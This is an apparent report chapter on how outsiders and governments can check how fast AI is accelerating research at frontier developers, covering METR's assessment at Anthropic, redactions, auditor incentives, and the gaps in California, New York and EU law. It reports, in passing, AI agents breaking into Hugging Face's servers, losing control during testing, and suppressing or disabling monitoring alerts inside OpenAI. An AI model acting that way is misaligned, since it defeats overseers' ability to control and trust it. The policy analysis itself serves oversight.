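For the acceleration assessment, METR did much more of the investigation itself. From 12 August to 29 October it had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model.

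One of the most useful things METR received was the date on which most employees could start using each unreleased model, which let it put those models on the same timeline as the models on sale. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The data on internal models rule out that argument, and including them raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. Even well-informed outsiders had underestimated the speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

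Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an evaluator working at a company's invitation can't insist on finishing a check.

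### How METR reached "twice as fast"

METR's published case starts from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4x. One explanation for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

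METR then combined the benchmarks with everything else it had seen, and most of the team settled on about 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or a language model can grade. Whether the gains extend to messier work is uncertain.

To work out how much of this came from AI, METR looked for other causes. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It could not rule out the others as easily, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Others said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. METR judged that causes other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. It called this figure subjective, and Anthropic's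 staff had no consensus on it.

Anthropic's policy compares the total pace of research with the earlier pace and requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the increase. If the pace rises from 1x to 2x and AI supplied 80% of the rise, the company can't subtract the other 20% and count the speedup as 1.8x, below a 2x threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR's findings did depend significantly on the redacted material, which included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR wrote that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without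 revealing what they covered.

METR could publish a table of the topics covered by the missing material, which includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check.

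Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since a rival could use an estimate of how much progress came from each stage of training to decide where to put its researchers. But anyone enforcing a threshold would also want this information, so an honest redaction policy and a dishonest one could black out many of the same lines. The amount of redaction is therefore weak evidence of motive.

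METR's conclusion takes the hidden evidence into account and is still close to the 1.9x that the public benchmark data gives, so the hidden evidence presumably didn't point strongly the other way. But readers can't check the cause of the speedup in the same way, so they have to take the 80% figure on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the project or see the unredacted report, notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration are redacted.

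Cotra also shows how far a reader can get from the headline figure alone. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument starts from the point that progress comes from better algorithms as well as from more computing power. If total progress doubles without extra growth in computing power, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then with the same computing power an algorithmic speedup of $s$ needs a labour speedup of

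$$L = s^2$$

That gives a range of 4x to 9x. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10x because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff had estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure depends on a simple model, so the two figures may be close by chance.

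Redaction does the most harm near the 2x threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. An estimate of "around twice" is useful to someone who thought the speedup was 1.2x, but not to someone who needs to know whether it is 1.9x or 2.1x. Full publication might not have settled this, because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

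### Which right matters most

A developer could mislead readers through redaction alone, without altering a word. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, of which seven point to a speedup above 2x and three to a speedup below it. If the developer redacts six of the seven, readers see three pieces of evidence for a speedup below 2x and only one for a speedup above it.

An evaluator that can publish its own conclusion can tell readers when the published evidence is unrepresentative. If it can publish evidence but not conclusions, redactions can mislead readers as effectively as a lie. An evaluator that has to make concessions in negotiation should therefore give up detail before it gives up the right to publish its conclusion. A developer close to a threshold would want the opposite, and would press hardest for control over the reported speedup figure.

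Anthropic gave METR inside access, but METR kept control of its own conclusions. Besides the estimate, it publicly contradicted Anthropic by publishing its view that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

This was a fairly easy test, though. Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares, and investors don't mind hearing that a company's research has doubled in speed. No law made a pause depend on the answer. METR's terms have not yet been tested in a case where one more decimal place would trigger a 90-day wait for the developer.

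The terms also differ a great deal from one review to the next, even between the same two organisations in the same autumn.

| Review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of the risk report, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Acceleration, published 5 November | Internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information |
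| Embedded evaluators, on the terms announced on 15 October | Access close to an employee's | Require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, with no veto |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, and that the reviewers changed only minor wording and some points of method, not their conclusions. However, the review was light and based on a single document. The more an evaluator sees, the more there is to redact, so developers that allow deep access will tend to publish the most heavily redacted reports. Ranking developers by how little they redact would therefore reward those that show evaluators the least.

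### A brief look inside OpenAI

METR had already worked inside another developer that summer, when OpenAI let it and Redwood Research examine records of the Hugging Face attack. Their report, published on 26 August, described the attack's scale and how far the agents had misbehaved. According to NPR, they called the investigation "brief".

A short investigation works better for a break-in than for estimating how much AI speeds up research. A break-in has a beginning and an end, and investigators can reconstruct most of what happened from the logs of those days. To estimate acceleration, an evaluator needs years of earlier data for comparison and must understand the research well enough to separate AI's contribution from everything else. METR needed eleven weeks for one company, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3x to 3x.

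OpenAI also had less to hide, because Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and OpenAI could not have stayed silent for long. When a developer hides how much AI speeds up its research, there is no victim to raise the alarm.

Evaluators with little time depend on their host to point them to the right records. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Korbak, whom the company dismissed a few weeks later. An evaluator who loses the one person who knows where the records are may need weeks to recover, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

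Evaluators on short visits also can't check what happens after they leave. METR and Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found some in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks for ordinary pre-release testing, and that researchers often share one rate-limited connection to the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. Evaluators who start just before a release miss those earlier stages.

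### Evaluators with a desk

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problems of time and access together. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, saying it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

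Under these terms Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Embedding outside evaluators within a developer makes several forms of concealment much harder. If the developer has never measured how much AI speeds up its research, evaluators with access to the logs can produce a figure themselves. If it chose the lowest of five estimates, they may hear about the other four from staff. Embedded evaluators can also come across information they didn't know to ask for, whereas visiting evaluators learn mostly what they request.

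A developer could still use these categories to hide how much AI speeds up its research. If lawyers commission the acceleration estimates, the company can call them privileged. Privilege protects communication with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so evaluators could get the same numbers from the research team, but only if they knew to ask. The company could also interpret "information about model architectures" to include much of what explains a speedup. The main check on this is that METR is free to call a redaction unjustified.

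Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. But resident examiners have sometimes failed to follow up adequately on problems they knew about. After the scandal over unrequested accounts at Wells Fargo, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, reviewed its own work in 2017. It found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints linked to staff gaming the sales incentives. They raised the matter with the head of the retail bank but did not investigate it fully, and the practice went on for years.

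Unlike METR's team, bank examiners have a legal right to stay, and the bank must pay for them through a levy. They have access to everything but publish almost nothing about individual banks, since supervisory findings are confidential. METR publishes more, though it has less access. Under the banking arrangement, fewer of an AI developer's secrets would become public, but the public would have to trust the examiners as well as the company.

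Plans to embed outside evaluators now extend beyond METR and Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would expand access for outside evaluators, and the company repeated this after dismissing its three safety staff in October. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For measuring acceleration, repeatability is harder to achieve than expertise, because METR's estimate combined private evidence with judgement, and a second team could easily have reached a different figure, such as 1.7x.

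### Auditors by accord and by statute

An evaluator forms its own view of a developer's models or practices, while an auditor checks whether the developer meets an existing written standard. A developer whose safety framework sets no threshold for how much AI speeds up its research can therefore pass an audit however large the speedup is, even if the audit is flawless.

In September 2026 the largest American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before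 anyone knows exactly what the audits will test. They could pick auditors likely to interpret those standards generously.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

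A company can't drop a statutory audit when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power. But a model's entire period of internal use could fall between two yearly audits. Amodei's outline for legislation sensibly asks for embedded evaluators as well as audits, because the evaluators would be there in the months between.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the checker

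Financial auditors faced this question long before AI evaluators did. Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and in the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from it in consulting fees than in audit fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then barred auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. A levy funds the regulator that inspects the auditors.

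An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much audit arrangements matter. Polluting plants there had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state regulator on 473 plants, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

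About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers soon repeated the measurements at a random fifth of the sites. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. If no auditor falsely accused a clean plant, the chance that a plant with a clean report was in fact breaking the limit was

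$$\frac{59-7}{100-7} \approx 56\%$$

A plant with a clean report was thus more likely than not to be over the limit.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, explain the difference. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

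Anthropic's public "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's 1.97x resemble the Gujarat readings just below the legal limit. Anthropic reported on itself, so no auditor shaded the result, and 1.97 may be correct. But an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would have the same incentive to report 1.9x that Gujarat's auditors had to report readings just below the limit.

METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from the companies it assesses, but it still depends on them for access and free tokens. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. METR noted in the acceleration report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Individual staff can also have conflicts of interest. One member of the METR team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed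 this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture meets that standard less clearly than METR might, because Accenture and Anthropic announced a business partnership in December 2025 that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is large enough that losing one evaluation contract wouldn't hurt it, but losing the partnership might.

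Six developers and perhaps five qualified teams are enough to assign evaluators by lottery, though having so few teams would make it awkward. Each developer could have the right to reject one team, to address genuine worries about secrecy. Paying evaluators centrally is simpler. Sixty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $30 million a year, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its current rate. Neither reform would do much good if a developer could still refuse or withdraw access, so a law would also have to guarantee access for a fixed term and let only a regulator end it early.

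The repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's engineers could measure the smoke from the same chimney again. Two honest teams estimating acceleration might get 1.4x and 2.2x from the same files, as METR's own alternative calculations did, so paying evaluators by how closely they agree would mostly teach them to guess each other's answer. A second team could instead check how the first collected its evidence, which doesn't require judging how fast research is going. It would look for documents the first team missed, summaries it accepted in place of raw logs, and estimates it was given but left out. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating a random fifth of the interviews and data requests would take five or six.

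## Reports to governments

A developer can end an outside evaluator's visit but can't lawfully refuse to file a report that a statute requires. California's SB 53 makes large developers report to the state on the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, but not on how much those models speed up their research.

### One report in California

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), according to its text in AGORA, requires developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and take in more than $500 million a year to publish a framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

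Suppose such a developer gives its researchers a new model in February, and its safety team estimates that research is now 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast. The team also assesses whether internal use of the model could contribute to a catastrophe and concludes that the risk is low. The developer sends a two-page summary of the assessment to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that the office has a confidential online portal for these summaries and for reports of critical safety incidents.

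The law requires "a summary of any assessment" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. A developer can therefore choose to report twice a year, and the office could object only that the schedule is unreasonable. A developer that made no assessment in a quarter seems to have nothing to summarise. It can't skip assessments forever, because it must follow its published framework, but it writes that framework and decides in it how often to assess.

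The two pages don't have to include an acceleration figure, test results, logs or the assessment itself. SB 53 doesn't list fast research among the causes of catastrophic risk, so the developer could leave out the estimates of 1.7x to 2.6x and still comply.

The office has to do very little with the summary once it arrives. Staff must limit access to colleagues with a specific need to know. They must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't require them to review summaries of internal use. The state may forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish anonymised annual accounts of both. Neither provision mentions the summaries. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, question the people who wrote it or inspect the developer's records. If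 an official noticed that a summary omitted research speed and asked about it, the developer could decline to answer.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries. The change protects trade secrets, but it also keeps the summaries from the people best able to notice an omission. An engineer who knows about the 2.6x estimate will probably never see the summary, and so can't report that it left the estimate out.

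### False statements and fines

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements isn't limited to public statements, so it should cover the confidential summaries. A developer that reports 1.9x from the range takes only a small legal risk because of the law's good-faith exemption, and one that reports no figure takes almost none because it has made no statement about speed.

The attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to send a summary, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. If a court treated each false summary as one violation, four in a year would cost the developer at most $4 million.

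Proof could also be hard to find later. When a developer redacts a document that it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the full version for five years. The law has no equivalent rule for the assessment behind a confidential summary. Extending the rule to these assessments would cost almost nothing, and an attorney general who became suspicious in 2028 could then find out what the developer knew in 2026.

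### Why internal use escapes the rules

Kwon and Casper compared California's law with New York's, the European Union's and a federal bill. They found three gaps in all of them: unclear scope, assessments at fixed times, and regulators who can't find out what exists.

California requires developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively", so it's unclear whether a model that 50 researchers use all day qualifies. The law also has a computing threshold, and the faster research moves, the sooner developers can train equally capable models below it. Suppose a model takes $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After about seven and a half months, the developer could train an equally capable model with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, which the law's definition wouldn't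 cover. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, that would take less than four months. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

Fixed assessments suit products that change only when the company issues a new version. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February, with more training and new tools. Each change looks too small to report. But if each one made the system 1.5% more productive, after 60 daily changes it would be about 2.4 times as productive as the assessed version ($1.015^{60} \approx 2.4$).

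Even a large, sudden change can fall between two reports. If Anthropic had filed summaries at the end of January and the end of April 2026, it would have given staff Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February and announced it on 7 April without filing a report in between, and the state would have learned of the model from the press.

Regulators' lack of information is the hardest gap to close because they need to know that a system exists before they can decide whether the law covers it or demand documents about it. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, far more than California can demand. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the company.

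Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as work the company relies on, or on a mechanical measure, such as the total computing power a model has used for inference. They note that mechanical measures are easier to verify but may track risk poorly. Ease of verification matters more when a developer wants to understate how much AI speeds up its research, because it is easier to dispute whether researchers "rely" on a model than to dispute the recorded hours it ran on the company's chips.

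### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's. It usefully adds a requirement that large developers register with the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew every two years. The state will therefore know which companies the law covers, but not which models they use internally.

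The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Delaney and colleagues point out that signatories must also describe how a model has been used, including to develop other models. But Kwon and Casper note that these detailed reports are due only when a developer places a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, European officials mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

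| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Same | General safety framework; detailed reports only for models on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Special power to check | None | None, but developers must register | Can demand documents and access to a model |
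| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company with $40 billion in revenue up to $1.2 billion for giving misleading answers to its requests. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use.

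The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market, and to AI systems that a provider puts into service there, including for its own use. To make an internal model useful, developers have to connect it to tools and company data, which arguably makes it part of an AI system put into service. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, then treats the model as placed on the market. Apollo Research finds four readings that could bring internal use within the Act, but says it is "not obviously" covered. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, although using a finished model to build its successor looks more like service than testing.

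The law firm Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same texts, that purely internal use generally falls outside the Act. It recognises two exceptions, which Freshfields, another law firm, also finds in the Commission's guidelines. The Act covers internal use if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. A research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the July attack on Hugging Face.

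The exception for essential use would give developers a reason to understate acceleration, because a low figure helps them argue that they owe European officials no report. Suppose a company launches a product after 12 months of work. If AI sped up the work 1.2x, staff would have needed about 14 months without it, so the company can plausibly say that the internal model was helpful but not essential. If the speedup was 4x, they would have needed four years, and the same claim would be hard to defend. Some developers could also try to stay outside the Act by keeping an internal model away from their European offices.

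### The first cases

The first public allegation of an SB 53 violation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was complying. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't comment on any investigation or confirm that one existed.

The Hugging Face attack in July was a better test of the reporting rules, and they failed it. California said the incident did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the statute, a critical safety incident has to involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers, but nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed a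 stronger bill, called the choice of the narrower law a mistake.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted without SB 53's reports. His office opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

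These are allegations, and a company may have fair reasons not to publish every minor incident. If the numbers are right, though, a government that could demand evidence learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. Bonta had grounds to issue a subpoena because of a well-known attack. An official who suspects that research is running faster than a developer admits would have much less evidence to justify one.

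The older law may also expose developers to larger losses than SB 53. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, plus any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations. An order to surrender profits would also take away some of what a developer gained, which no fine under SB 53 is large enough to do.

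OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. The state's evidence includes OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's lawyers may well advise it to write the next such report more cautiously.

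### What companies leave out elsewhere

Companies in other industries have had to report on themselves for much longer, and they often leave out the worst news. Listed American companies, for example, should disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that these companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when someone exposed a withheld one.

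The researchers concluded that managers disclose the milder attacks and hide the more severe ones. Part of the larger price fall may have been investors' reaction to the concealment, and the study could not include attacks that nobody discovered. From the price changes, the researchers estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that it happened. If AI developers behaved similarly, the government would get an honest figure for how much AI speeds up their research mainly when it already partly suspected the truth.

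American employers must record workplace injuries, and the government estimates the national total from a sample of their records. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman and colleagues, 2006) matched these records in Michigan with other sources, such as workers' compensation claims. The official system had missed 61% of cases, or up to 68% when the estimate included cases that appeared in no source. Employers didn't hide all of these, since some workers never reported their injuries and the national survey excludes some groups, such as the self-employed.

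Some of the undercounting was deliberate, however. Employers generally have to record injuries that need more than first aid. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed health practitioners who treat workplace injuries. More than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to give less treatment than a patient needed, to keep the injury off the records. An AI developer near a threshold could similarly reorganise a research project so that it falls below the threshold, and then report the result accurately.

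The office also found that federal inspectors who audited injury records didn't always have to interview the workers. An audit that only compares company documents with each other will miss anything the company didn't record.

### A fuller report

Delaney and colleagues have written a reporting standard for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. It covers the danger that a model causes harm on its own initiative and the danger that an employee misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer has to argue from evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

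Means covers whether the model or employee is able to cause the harm unnoticed. Motive covers whether they are inclined to, which a developer might test by giving a model an apparently unmonitored chance to misbehave. Opportunity covers whether permissions and monitoring would stop them. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken as models improve, so they want developers to build a case on all three.

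Under the standard, a developer reports every three months, and also within 14 days whenever a new internal model or an incident undermines its previous argument. For Claude Mythos Preview, the deadline would have been 10 March 2026, four weeks before the public announcement.

As evidence on means, developers would report several measures of research automation, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, and how spending on AI inference compares with researchers' salaries. They would also have to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. A developer that reported a 1.9x speedup from a range of 1.7x to 2.6x would have to disclose the range.

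Developers have no legal duty to follow the standard, though, and it doesn't require a single acceleration figure. It considers only sabotage, misuse and theft, so a developer with well-behaved, well-guarded models could pass while its research ran at three times its normal speed. Developers also decide for themselves whether a new model has undermined their earlier argument.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. They argue that this lets policymakers learn about a fast-changing technology before committing to strict rules. They also think California needs stronger ways to evaluate models, fuller information on serious incidents and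 a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

Governments don't yet have most of what they would need to check reports about internal deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance and depending on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California will also have to compete for people who could check the reports. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

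In October 2026 the same advocacy group proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would make research automation the subject of the report, instead of a detail that a developer may mention under catastrophic risk. The proposal would still need to specify the measures companies must report, because "our researchers use AI extensively for coding and experiments" would be true whether AI sped up research 1.2x or 4x.

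A useful quarterly form could be short, asking for every estimate of acceleration the company made that quarter, the method behind each, the date staff gained access to each new model, and the share of computing power used by research agents. Each year, the government could choose at random one of each developer's four reports from the past year and demand the files behind it. A developer that falsified one report would have a one-in-four chance of having it checked, while one that understated its acceleration in all four would be certain to have a false report checked. If each such check exposed the falsehood half the time, a developer that filed only false reports for two years would have a 75% chance of being caught.

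### Arguments for keeping the duty light

Developers' main objection is that reports contain secrets. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a different Californian law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). A detailed account of how a company automates research would be at least as valuable to a rival as information about its training data.

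Confidential filing reduces the risk that reports will expose developers' research methods, but doesn't remove it. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' unpublished financial results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. A government database of every leading AI developer's research methods would be a much more valuable target.

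The figures most useful to an overseer differ from those most useful to a rival. Anthropic has already published the share of research tasks that Claude leads, and let METR publish an estimated speedup of about 2x. Anthropic mostly redacted details, such as where the algorithmic gains came from. A law could require companies to report the figures in writing and let inspectors read the details on company premises without taking copies. Kwon and Casper note that bank, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercially sensitive information.

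The burden of reporting is a weaker objection for companies this large, and SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from reporting on internal use. The main burden is on the time of safety staff, who might otherwise be testing models, but filing estimates that already exist would take them very little time. There is also some evidence that checks needn't harm a business. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with similar ones it hadn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected ones, and the researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

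AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for restraint for a different reason. AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, so it says regulation should start with transparency. This is a good reason not to write a limit on acceleration into law, but it doesn't justify vague reports, because a developer that has to disclose its acceleration can still go as fast as it likes. Measures of acceleration do go out of date, so the agency should be able to revise the reporting form every year without new legislation.

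Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups want more than disclosure. In September, they wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal safety standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

A heavier reporting duty could also lead developers to measure less, and OpenAI's experience in California gives them another reason to worry about what they put in writing. A law that also required the measurement would have to set the dates and methods itself.

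## Evidence that does not pass through the developer

A developer that filed no reports, let in no evaluators and kept its staff quiet would still need electricity, employees and customers. Outsiders already track developers' buildings, hiring and products, and could try to estimate from them how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's September statement that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" is true of the research itself.

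### Buildings, power and chips

AI data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI finds them through news reports, building permits and satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so analysts count the cooling units outside a building, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

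Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates for data centers are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It is less sure which chips the data centers contain, and often assumes that a company installs chips a quarter after buying them. Coverage is a bigger problem. On 3 December 2026, Epoch's database included about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

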